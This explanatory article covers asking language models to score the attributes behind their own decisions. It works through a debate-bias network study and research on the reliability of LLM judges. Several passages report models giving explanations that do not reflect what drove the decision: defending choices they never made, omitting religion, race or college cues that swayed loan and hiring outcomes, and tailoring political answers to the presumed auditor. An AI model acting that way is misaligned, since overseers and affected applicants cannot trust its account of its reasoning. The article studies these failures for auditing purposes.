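# Asking a language model to score the factors in its own decisions: methods and limits of validity

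## What does it mean to ask a language model to score the factors in its decision?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one fragment at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of earlier text. Organisations now use these models to make judgements, such as which loan to approve, which of two answers is better, or whom to interview. Because the models answer questions in ordinary language, people can also ask them to explain a judgement and to put the explanation into numbers. The numbers usually refer to attributes, which are properties of a case that might affect the decision, such as a speaker's clarity or a drug's safety. Researchers and auditors treat these numbers as evidence about how the model decides. How good the evidence is depends on what the model was asked and on what someone wants to conclude from the answer.

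Suppose a charity is hiring a grants officer and gives a model the files of two applicants, Dana and Lee. Dana has nine years in similar jobs, while Lee has four but writes better. The model ranks Lee first. A manager then asks it to score both applicants on experience, writing and fit with the charity. It gives Dana 8, 5 and 7, and Lee 5, 9 and 8. These scores seem to explain why the model ranked Lee first.

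Such a table is attractive for practical reasons. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many organisations screen résumés with general-purpose models not adapted to the task, and that outsiders who want to check the results rarely have a large set of résumés with a known correct ranking. Other ways of explaining a model are harder to use. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods for computing the influence of each input word scale poorly to the largest models, and that reverse-engineering a network takes advanced expertise. A prompted score takes one more query, anyone can read it, and an auditor can get it from a commercial model without seeing the network's internals.

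### Three different requests

The manager's question could have meant several things. "How much relevant experience does Dana have, from 0 to 10?" is a request for an attribute score, a rating of the applicant. Jenny, Billeter and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Jungle of Bias*, collected ratings of this kind, between 0 and 1, for speakers in US presidential debates. An attribute score is evidence of how the model interprets the file on that attribute. It does not show whether the attribute affected the ranking, since a model that had never ranked anybody could give the same score.

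Raters can agree about the attributes of two responses and still disagree about how much to value those attributes. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people and 21 language models compared two responses. All seven people found response A more qualified (hedged and cautious) and response B more direct, but two preferred A overall and five preferred B. The models also split, 8 to 13, although none of them found B more qualified or A more direct.

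A reported weight is a model's answer to a question such as "How much did experience count in your ranking?" It is a statement about the decision that someone can check against the model's other choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, asked models for reported weights after training them to choose on behalf of fictional characters, for instance between washing machines that differ in noise and price.

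"Count" is ambiguous here. Experience might weigh heavily in the model's rankings generally and still contribute nothing to this one, if Dana and Lee had equal amounts of it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) distinguishes an attribute's weight from its contribution to a particular choice, which is the weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. A manager who asks how much experience counted could be given either one, with no sign of which.

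The manager might also ask only for the attribute that counted most, which is the coarsest form of reported weight. Freedman and Toni had models choose between two options and name the most important attribute in the same short line, such as "A. Safety." This answer is easy to compare with the attribute that best explains the choice statistically, but it doesn't show how much each attribute counted. A model would answer "writing" whether writing had 90 per cent of the weight or only 36 per cent, with experience at 34. In a separate query, Freedman and Toni also asked for a "decisiveness" score between 0 and 1 for every attribute. Jenny and colleagues used the same scale for ratings of speakers, so the scale alone doesn't show what a score measures.

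### How the number gets onto the page

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a digit. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model generates text one token at a time. The text so far determines the network's internal state, and that state determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats.

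A language model generates a rating the same way it generates any other word. When the manager asks about Dana's fit, the model might assign a probability of 45 per cent to "7", 40 per cent to "8" and 15 per cent to "9". Most systems print the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes. Here the most likely token is "7", while the average over the distribution is 7.7. Wang and colleagues found that the average matched human preferences better than the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons, so the printed digit leaves out useful information.

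This cycle does not require the network to look up a record of how it ranked the applicants. The network produces a "7" because that was a probable continuation of the text. Something that happened during the ranking may have made it probable, or people may simply tend to write numbers like that about similar files.

Which of these is possible depends partly on where the manager asks. The context is the text that a model has available when it generates a token. If the manager opens a new conversation and pastes in the two files, the context contains no trace of the earlier ranking. The network's parameters, the fixed numbers that training produced, are unchanged, but the internal states that produced the ranking are gone. The model can only work through the files again or fall back on what people usually want in a grants officer. Its answer may still be right, since the same parameters produce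 both the ranking and the report. Atkinson and colleagues use a fresh context so that the model cannot infer the weights it gave the factors from its earlier choices.

In the same conversation, the model can take that shortcut, because it can read that Lee came first and generate reasons that suit Lee. Shkolnikov shows that such a report may reveal little about the past. Two models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. Yet when the models were later asked for the secret choice, their answers spread across the ten options. Once a choice appeared in the text, the model's later preference matched it about 99 per cent of the time, and its explanations followed it too.

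Models also tend to keep an answer they can see. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, gave models a second chance at questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see the first one and in 32.5 per cent when the researchers hid it. Models can even defend a choice they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33.0 per cent. Some models relied on their own written reasons to resist the false claim. When the first turn contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, though six models still caught the error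 almost every time.

A model in the same conversation may have more than its own words to go on, because the network stores intermediate results for earlier text and uses them in later computation. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) altered those stored results to add a concept such as "love" or "death", left the visible text unchanged, and asked a 32-billion-parameter model whether anyone had injected a concept. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also explained how a model might notice an injection, the probability rose from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Some information about earlier processing can therefore reach a later answer, at least under favourable prompting.

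### Correlation, weight and cause

Suppose the charity runs the model on several hundred pairs of applicants and keeps both the attribute scores and the rankings. Two quantities correlate when they tend to rise and fall together, and the usual coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. If the applicant with the higher writing score usually ranks first, writing scores correlate with rank, whatever the reason.

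A regression weight describes how the outcome shifts with one attribute while the other attributes in the equation stay fixed. For choices between two options researchers commonly use logistic regression, which for the charity would be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_E d_E + \beta_W d_W + \beta_F d_F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model chooses the applicant whose file comes first, and each $d$ is that applicant's lead in experience, writing or fit. The $\beta$s are the weights, and $\beta_0$ measures any tendency to choose whoever comes first. With $\beta_W = 0.8$, each extra point of lead in writing multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 2.2. When a researcher fits an equation of this kind to a language model's choices, the equation is called a behavioural model and its $\beta$s are called revealed weights.

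Writing has a causal effect on the ranking if changing the writing, and nothing else, changes the ranking. The charity could test this with an intervention, by editing the writing in Lee's letter and running the model again. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to many files. It makes two versions of each file, one that promotes an attribute and one that diminishes it, and looks at the files on which the two decisions differ. If the attribute has no systematic influence, each version should get the more favorable decision in about half of those files.

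A confounder influences two other variables and so makes them correlate even when neither causes the other. For example, a famous university on the résumé might raise both the model's writing score and the applicant's rank. Writing scores would then predict rank even if the model ignored the writing when it ranked, and the regression would give writing a weight unless it also included the university as a variable.

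A mediator is a variable through which another variable affects an outcome. For example, long experience may help people write better applications, and better applications may rank higher. If the regression includes both experience and writing quality, the weight on experience measures only the part of its effect that doesn't go through writing. That weight could be small even if experience had a large overall effect on rank.

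### Three claims that need different evidence

The manager's table might support the claim that the scores predict the decision. The charity could test this by checking whether the scores identify the winner among applicants not used to fit the equation. Showing that an attribute caused the decision requires an intervention or strong assumptions about confounders. Showing that the model knows what caused its decision requires still more, because its report must be correct and must also depend on the process it describes.

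The famous university was an example of a factor that predicts a decision without causing it. The table can also leave out causes. For example, a table of experience, writing and fit has no row for the order or layout of the résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that when models compare résumés in pairs, the order of presentation significantly changes which one they pick. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) kept the qualifications fixed and varied the length, structure, polish and layout of the text. This changed the result of the comparison between two applicants in 29.6 per cent of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.4 per cent for Mistral-7B. Both are small models, and larger ones may be steadier.

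An attribute can also change decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. In one loan-approval test by Arcuschin and colleagues, a sentence about religious affiliation made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates by race and gender when prompts include realistic company details. It also reports biases from cues such as college affiliation that did not appear in the models' written reasoning.

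A model's report can also be accurate by luck. A model might say that experience counted most in a hiring decision only because people usually say so about hiring. If experience did count most, the report is accurate even though it isn't based on the model's internal state. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) therefore requires a causal link between the internal state and the report for it to count as introspection, a condition that other researchers call grounding. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes describe their internal states accurately but usually fail.

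### Plausible and faithful explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation plausible when it convinces people or resembles human reasoning, and faithful when it accurately reflects the process behind the decision. In an example from Comșa and Shanahan, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. The description is plausible because a poet might well do that, but it isn't faithful because the model had no means of reading aloud.

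In the charity's case, the faithful explanation could be "Lee's file came second", even though only "Lee writes better" sounds plausible. The manager can therefore judge very little from an explanation's fluency. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that people often find a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that these proxies rest on different assumptions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simple one, in which a faithful explanation should mention a detail of the prompt if changing that detail flips the decision. The worry behind the test is that tendencies from training can shape both the decision and the explanation, much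 as the university shaped both score and rank.

Explanations that fall short of this standard may still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. An auditor could use such explanations to predict the charity's next rankings. But to tell Dana why Lee got the job, the charity would have to change the files and rerun the ranking.

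## How does one study go from attribute scores to a map of a model's decision?

Editing a file and rerunning the model tests one attribute at a time, which is slow when a decision might depend on a hundred of them. In *Navigating the Ocean of Biases*, Jenny, Billeter and colleagues (2023) looked for a faster way to find out whether a language model favoured one party's speakers in US presidential debates and, if so, through which attributes. They had the model score the speakers on 103 attributes, computed how the scores correlate, and drew a network whose arrows they read as dependencies between the model's judgements.

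The researcher first chooses attributes that matter for the task, then prompts the model to score each case on them, and finally estimates from the scores how the attributes interact. These steps aren't specific to politics, so a charity could do the same with job applications.

The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a version of ChatGPT from June 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists its shutdown date as September 13, 2024, two months before Jenny and colleagues published the final version of the study, *Exploring the Jungle of Bias*, at a workshop. The study's findings about political bias describe a retired model, so nobody can rerun the study on it through OpenAI's interface.

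Later studies have also found a lean to the left. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures the slant of models' writing on political issues, reports a Democrat-leaning bias in every model it covers, across 20 issues, but says its results cannot determine the cause. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) ran three standard political questionnaires on six frontier models and argues that the measured lean partly reflects the model's guess about who is asking. The network was supposed to explain where such a lean comes from, which is still an open question.

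### Party, debate score and what lies between them

In the debate data, Democratic speakers got higher scores for arguing well than Republican speakers. The gap alone shows little about its cause. The model might rate speakers lower for being Republican, or it might penalise interruptions by anyone, and the Republicans in these debates might have interrupted more.

To keep such explanations apart, Jenny and colleagues use the Standard Fairness Model, a template for causal diagrams from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022). It has four parts:

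- the protected attribute, X, such as gender, race or religion;
- the outcome, Y, such as a hiring decision or a salary;
- the mediators, W, which lie between X and Y;
- the confounders, Z, which X does not influence.

To use the template, an analyst only has to put each variable in the right group and decide whether hidden common causes connect the groups. The analyst doesn't need to know how the variables inside a group affect each other.

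For the debates, X is the speaker's party and Y is the debate score, the model's rating of how well the speaker argues. Tone, clarity and interruptions are candidate mediators, since a party may attract or train people who speak in a certain way. The year of the debate could be a confounder if, say, one party had more of the speakers in years when debates were calmer.

The diagram splits the effect of party into a direct part, which bypasses the mediators, and an indirect part, which goes through them. *PopResume* (2026) makes the same split for language models that screen résumés. In the debates, a direct effect would mean that two speakers who argue in the same way get different scores because they belong to different parties. An indirect effect is harder to judge, because a model that lowers scores for interruptions may be doing what a fair judge should do. Jenny and colleagues similarly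 point out that a connection between party and score need not be a bias, since people with certain traits may choose one party over the other.

### Collecting the scores

The transcripts cover 47 presidential and vice-presidential debates, about 810,000 words. The researchers cut them into 419 overlapping slices of 2,500 tokens, or roughly 1,900 words, and drew 150 slices at random. They wanted slices long enough to give context and short enough to stay near one topic. The sample has 122 speakers, including some audience members.

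The attributes were chosen less systematically. The team discussed what makes an argument good, asked GPT-4 what they had overlooked, and made small corrections where some areas seemed to have too many attributes. They say they had no further reason for the exact selection, which ranges from clarity, use of evidence and respectfulness to the effect the speaker's proposals would have on the poor. The selection matters because a variable missing from the list can't appear in the network, even if it drives half of the scores that do appear.

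Each query gave the model one slice, one speaker's name and one attribute. The instructions defined a scale from 0 (complete absence of the quality) to 1 (the strongest possible degree), with 0.5 for an average person in an average situation. When asked whether Ross Perot, an independent candidate, used an academic tone in one slice, the model returned 0.2. The researchers set the sampling temperature to 0 so that the model would always output its most likely token.

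They had first tried asking for several attributes in one query, but found that this introduced bias between the scores. Separate queries stop the model from adjusting one score to fit another it can see, but a good overall impression of a speaker can still raise every rating (the halo effect).

The researchers worded many attributes in several ways and averaged the scores. Clarity had three wordings, and the debate score had four: how well the speaker argues, how good the arguments are, whether they improve the debate, and whether they increase the chance of winning the election. The last is a different question from the others, and its scores had a visibly different distribution. Jenny and colleagues compare prompting to running a social survey, where wording often causes problems, and think their own questions could be refined.

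The full run took 81,621 queries and cost about $321. The researchers estimate that human raters paid $20 an hour would have cost about $328,000, which explains much of the method's appeal.

### From correlations to arrows

The 2023 version of the study describes the scores as a way into the model's "hidden, inner decision process". That claim requires strong evidence because the model answered every query about a text separately. Its tone rating was not in the context when it generated the debate score, so neither number can have caused the other. An arrow from tone to debate score can only mean that some internal assessment, which the tone rating reflects, also affected the debate score.

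To estimate the arrows, the study uses partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables once the part that a third variable can predict is gone from both. If $C$ stands for ordinary correlation, the partial correlation of variables $i$ and $k$ with variable $j$ removed is

$$PC_{ik}^{j} = \frac{C_{ik} - C_{ij}C_{kj}}{\sqrt{(1 - C_{ij}^{2})(1 - C_{kj}^{2})}}$$

The influence of $j$ on the pair is the amount by which the correlation falls:

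$$d_{ik}^{j} = C_{ik} - PC_{ik}^{j}$$

The activity dependency of $i$ on $j$ is the average of this influence over all the variables $k$ that $i$ could correlate with, where $N$ is the number of variables:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}^{j}$$

A large $D_{ij}$ means that much of $i$'s correlation with other variables disappears when $j$ is removed. An activity dependency network shows this as an arrow from $j$ to $i$.

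Three variables are enough to see how it works. Let party be 1 for a Democrat and 0 for a Republican, and let tone be the model's rating of how professional the speaker sounds. Suppose that debate score and party correlate at 0.43, score and tone at 0.60, and tone and party at 0.50. The numbers are invented for the example, although 0.43 is also the correlation between score and party in the study. With tone removed, the correlation between score and party becomes

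$$\frac{0.43 - 0.60 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.60^2)(1 - 0.50^2)}} = \frac{0.13}{0.693} = 0.188$$

It has dropped from 0.43 to 0.188, so the influence of tone on this pair is 0.242. With score removed instead, the correlation between tone and party becomes

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.60 \times 0.43}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.60^2)(1 - 0.43^2)}} = \frac{0.242}{0.722} = 0.335$$

The influence of score on this pair is therefore 0.165. The same calculation for party gives an influence of 0.108 on the correlation between score and tone.

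The last step is to take an average. With three variables, the formula adds two terms and divides by two. One term is always zero, because it involves the correlation of $i$ with itself, which stays 1 whatever the analyst removes. Each dependency is therefore half of the corresponding influence.

| Dependency | Value of D | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Score on tone | 0.121 | tone → score |
| Tone on score | 0.082 | score → tone |
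| Party on tone | 0.121 | tone → party |
| Tone on party | 0.054 | party → tone |
| Party on score | 0.082 | score → party |
| Score on party | 0.054 | party → score |

The arrow from tone to score (0.121) is stronger than the arrow from score to tone (0.082). The arrow from party to score is among the weakest in the table, so a graph of only the strongest arrows would leave it out. A reader of that graph might conclude that the model scores speakers on their tone and that their party has little effect.

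That conclusion would be premature, because the same comparison in the table also makes party depend on tone (0.121 against 0.054) and even on the debate score. Barack Obama was a Democrat long before ChatGPT rated his tone, so the rating can't have affected his party. The arrows point away from tone because tone has the strongest correlations with the other two variables, so removing it makes the most difference.

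The measure comes from stock market research with a more modest aim. Kenett, Tumminello and colleagues (2010), in *Dominating Clasp of the Financial Sector Revealed by Partial Correlation Analysis*, wanted to know which of 300 large New York stocks accounted for most of the correlation among the others, and found that financial stocks did. They warn that partial correlation "should not be intended as a causality measure", because many causal relationships can make the same two variables correlate, but add that it is a step towards causal inference because it excludes some possibilities. Psychologists face a similar problem with networks of symptoms and attitudes. According to Ryan, Bringmann and Schuurman (2022), in *The Challenge of Generating Causal Hypotheses Using Network Models*, these networks are popular in large part because people expect causal insight from them, although nobody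 presents them as tools for discovering causes.

### Six causal orders, one set of correlations

The problem with the arrows is broader than the odd result about party. $D$ can't be evidence for one causal order of score, tone and party over another. Suppose each variable is a weighted sum of the earlier ones plus independent noise. For each of the six possible orders, some set of weights reproduces the correlations of 0.43, 0.60 and 0.50 exactly. Since $D$ depends only on the correlations, it has the same value under all six orders.

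Outside knowledge helps a little. Party came first, which eliminates four of the orders. In the first of the two that remain, party affects tone and both affect the score. With all variables on a common scale (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the equations are

$$\text{tone} = 0.50\,\text{party} + \text{noise}$$
$$\text{score} = 0.51\,\text{tone} + 0.17\,\text{party} + \text{noise}$$

In the other order, party affects the score and both affect tone:

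$$\text{score} = 0.43\,\text{party} + \text{noise}$$
$$\text{tone} = 0.47\,\text{score} + 0.30\,\text{party} + \text{noise}$$

The first pair of equations describes a model that responds mostly to tone. Party has a direct effect of 0.17 on the score and an indirect effect of 0.26 through tone. In the second pair, tone has no effect on the score, and the whole 0.43 is a direct effect of party. A halo effect could produce this second pattern if an overall verdict on the speaker spills over into the tone rating. Someone asking whether the model discriminates by party would draw very different conclusions from the two pairs, and no amount of debate data of this kind could distinguish them.

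*Positivity in Linear Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) states that, in linear models with normally distributed variables, two causal diagrams fit exactly the same data when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. A v-structure is two arrows pointing to the same variable from variables that are not linked to each other. If every pair of variables is linked, there are no v-structures, so all six orders are equivalent.

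Correlations sometimes narrow the choice of diagram when a link is missing. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (Zhang, Chen and Moustaki, 2026) works through an example with three variables whose correlations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. These match the debate example, except that the correlation between score and party is 0.30 instead of 0.43. Because 0.30 is exactly 0.60 times 0.50, the partial correlation between score and party is zero after controlling for tone, so they need no direct link. Three diagrams fit these correlations: a chain from party through tone to score, the same chain reversed, and a diagram in which tone causes both party and score. The data rule out a diagram in which party and score separately cause tone, because party and score would then be uncorrelated.

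In this special case, knowing that party came first would leave only the chain from party through tone to score. The evidence would be the vanished partial correlation, not the difference between two values of $D$. The argument would also have to assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the three variables, which is hard to accept for debate ratings because every query includes the same transcript and speaker's name. Jenny and colleagues call their networks a simple method with limited expressiveness and reliability, and hope to replace them with other ways of estimating a network.

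### What the map contained

The researchers first looked at plain correlations with the debate score and found them unreliable. The correlation between score and party depended strongly on how they defined the score. Clarity seemed to matter less when the question was about winning the election or improving the debate than with the other wordings.

The networks looked more orderly. In one, an arrow runs from clarity to decorum, and another arrow connects interruptions with respectfulness. No arrow connects party directly to the debate score. Jenny and colleagues take this to indicate that correlation-based estimates exaggerate the bias, and that direct discrimination by party may not explain the gap.

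The missing arrow is weak evidence for that. The published graphs show only the strongest connections, to keep them readable, so a link between party and score may be too weak to appear. More seriously, $D$ can miss a direct effect. Suppose tone and party were uncorrelated, while score still correlated at 0.43 with party and at 0.60 with tone. In a linear model where party and tone both affect the score, party's effect would then be entirely direct. Yet controlling for party would raise the correlation between score and tone from 0.60 to 0.66, and the dependency of score on party would be −0.03. This is because the formula measures how far party accounts for the score's correlations with other attributes, and in this example party accounts for none of them. The real data are less extreme, since party correlated with many of the ratings, but a low value of $D$ still can't rule out direct discrimination.

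A second network compares the attributes connected to the debate score with those connected to empathy. It links the score mostly to formal qualities of an argument, such as objectivity, accessibility and coherence, rather than emotional ones. The researchers suggest that this might explain part of the party gap. If the model overlooks relevant attributes on which one party does well, that party gets lower scores even if the model has no preference between parties. This is possible, but empathy is a poor example. The model rated Democrats as more empathetic, with a correlation of 0.74 between empathy and party, so ignoring empathy should lower the Democrats' scores, but they had the higher scores.

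The study's practical advice is more reliable than the arrows in its map. Jenny and colleagues warn against retraining a model on the assumption that it discriminates directly, because the retraining could disturb other associations that were harmless or useful. Developers have reason to follow this advice whenever they don't know the source of a bias, whether or not the network indicates one.

### Two checks on the network

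The researchers first tested how much the network depends on the particular slices they drew. They used a bootstrap, which creates new data sets by drawing repeatedly from the original one, so that some observations appear several times and others not at all. They computed the network for each of 2,000 such samples, then counted how often the strongest arrows of the average network were also among the strongest in the individual samples.

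| Measure | Top 10 arrows | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often an arrow returned (consistency) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average value of D | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation of D | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

(The study's caption gives 200 where its table has 100.)

Among 103 attributes there are about 10,500 possible arrows, so the same ten would be very unlikely to keep returning by chance. The strongest arrows reflect a stable pattern in this model's ratings, but it is less certain how well they would hold up with new speakers. The same politicians appear in many slices and neighbouring slices overlap, so a bootstrap that treats the ratings as independent will make the network look more stable than it is.

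Stability doesn't show that an arrow is causal. A common cause can keep two ratings correlated in every sample, so the arrow between them appears every time. In the worked example, the impossible arrow from tone to party is exactly as strong as the arrow from tone to score, and with enough data both would pass the bootstrap.

For the other check, the researchers put a changed value for one attribute into the prompt, along with the debate text, and asked the model for a second attribute. Suppose the model had originally given a speaker 0.6 for clarity. One query would state a clarity of 0.7 and another 0.5. If the model answered with debate scores of 0.72 and 0.66, the measured influence of clarity would be the difference, 0.06. Jenny and colleagues report clear similarities between these results and the network's estimates of what influences the debate score.

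This is an intervention, so if the debate score changes, the stated clarity mark caused the change. But the transcript is the same in both queries, so the check tests only how one number in a prompt affects another. People who give a speaker one high mark on a score sheet often give other high marks too, and a model trained on their text may follow a high clarity mark with a high overall mark. It could do so even if clarity played no part when it scored the speaker from the transcript alone. Testing the effect of clarity itself would require changing the speaker's words.

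The comparison also doesn't establish which way the arrows point, because it tests how other attributes influence the debate score but not how the debate score influences them. If a higher stated debate score also raised the clarity rating, the same procedure would support arrows in both directions. Checking every pair both ways would have taken a lot of computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attributes. The researchers tested individual connections and left a complete comparison to future work.

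## How should attribute scores be elicited, and how reliable are they?

Jenny and colleagues asked about one attribute at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1, at temperature 0, and averaged the scores across several wordings. Different choices might have produced different scores and so a different network. Researchers have since tested many of these choices, mostly on "judges", which are language models that rate essays, summaries or chatbot replies. Few of the tests used ratings to explain a decision, but the rating task is much the same.

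*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with model judges, advises defining what to measure before deciding how to score it. For the charity, the definition depends on the manager's purpose. If the manager wants to know how well Lee writes, the standard is the opinion of skilled readers. If the manager wants to explain the ranking, the score should reflect the model's own assessment of Lee's writing, even if no skilled reader would agree with it.

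### The numbers on the scale

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before answering) rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. They tested each model with every combination of four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three levels of prompt detail, for a total of 120 designs per task. They converted all ratings to the 1–7 scale and compared them with the average rating from 10 or 15 people per sentence.

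The typical design's mean rating was only 0.11 points from the human mean. But changing the scale while keeping the same model and level of detail shifted the mean toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5 per cent of the range. Most of this shift came from the scale that runs from −3 to 3. A harmless sentence belongs at −3, but a model may treat 0 as "not toxic", and 0 becomes a 4 after conversion. Among the other scales, the choice moved toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average. Longer prompts that explained the values also reduced the problem.

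The two finer scales had a smaller error per sentence than the two coarser ones (0.44 against 0.55 points). This is weak evidence that finer scales reduce error, because the coarser pair includes the problematic scale.

A centred scale is easy to avoid, but every numerical scale has a direction. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow a number or the description attached to it. The paper reversed the scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and left the criteria unchanged. If a judge follows the descriptions, subtracting its reversed five-point score from 6 should give its original score.

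Models sometimes give a different rating when they get the same question twice, even at temperature 0. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal scale a second time and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of items with the same score in both normal runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share with the same score in a normal and a reversed run. On a set of summaries, the judges Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 had almost the same $A_{\text{flip}}$, 0.81 and 0.82. But Gemma repeated its own scores 98 per cent of the time and gpt-5.4 only 86 per cent, so reversing the scale cost Gemma about four times as much agreement (0.169 against 0.042).

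In 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal reduced agreement by more than a rerun did, and in 30 the extra loss exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.02. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger losses than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

These judges seem to have some tendency to give high numbers to good things, even when low numbers mean better. That could distort scores for attributes where more is worse, such as interruptions. A model might understate the interruptions of a speaker who argues well, and the two ratings would then correlate for a reason unrelated to the debate. Kim and colleagues didn't test attributes of this kind. They found that averaging scores from the two scale directions, after converting them to a common scale, raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 settings. The gains were small,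 and using both directions requires twice as many ratings.

### Which attributes get steady ratings

Reliability also varies by attribute. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a method that exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the properties of the questions. They gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. From the ratings, a statistical model estimated a hidden quality $\theta$ for each text, with some uncertainty $\sigma$. Marginal reliability is then

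$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

This is the share of the variation that reflects differences between texts instead of measurement error. By convention, 0.7 is acceptable. $C_V$ measures how much the judge's behaviour changes across the four prompts. For each prompt, the researchers computed how widely $\theta$ varies among texts with the same rating. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of that figure across prompts divided by its mean, and they wanted it to be at most 0.10.

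No judge met both standards on every attribute. The range of $\rho$ across the seven judges shows how uneven the results were:

| Attribute | Texts | Reliability (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Summaries | 0.84–0.94 |
| Coherence | Assistant replies | 0.40–0.68 |
| Complexity | Assistant replies | 0.77–0.89 |
| Consistency with the source | Summaries | 0.55–0.91 |
| Understandability | Dialogue | 0.34–0.53 |

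Coherence scores are reliable for summaries but unreliable for assistant replies, so an attribute's reliability on one kind of text is weak evidence of its reliability on another. A low $\rho$ can occur even when the judge is careful. Understandability, for example, was scored yes or no, and if nearly every reply is understandable, there is hardly any variation to measure. An auditor would have to check each attribute's reliability on the cases being audited.

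More detailed instructions often made ratings steadier. For the naturalness of dialogue, GPT-4o's $C_V$ fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the model also reasoned in writing first. But written reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's $C_V$ from 0.21 to 0.47. Lengthening the scale from three points to five improved $\rho$ somewhat, but lengthening it to seven brought no consistent further gain.

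A more detailed prompt can also make a model stricter. In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3 per cent of the models' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 per cent with the longest, although overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Halo and how to measure it

Halo occurs when an overall impression influences separate ratings, making them correlate more than they should. It is hard to know how much they should correlate. People who write grammatically often argue well too, so a strong correlation between marks for grammar and argument may be accurate.

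*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited how 12 models from four providers marked 2,377 student essays. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores. The models marked each essay at least three times, except for one model that didn't mark the English essays because its provider had cut off access. The ENEM rubric covers five competencies, each marked from 0 to 200 in steps of 40.

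The audit first predicts what mark each judge should give. Leaving out a term for the repetition, the prediction comes from

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th possible mark, $\theta_n$ is the quality of essay $n$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of judge $j$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of competency $d$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching mark $k$ from the one below. A residual is the difference between the actual and the predicted mark.

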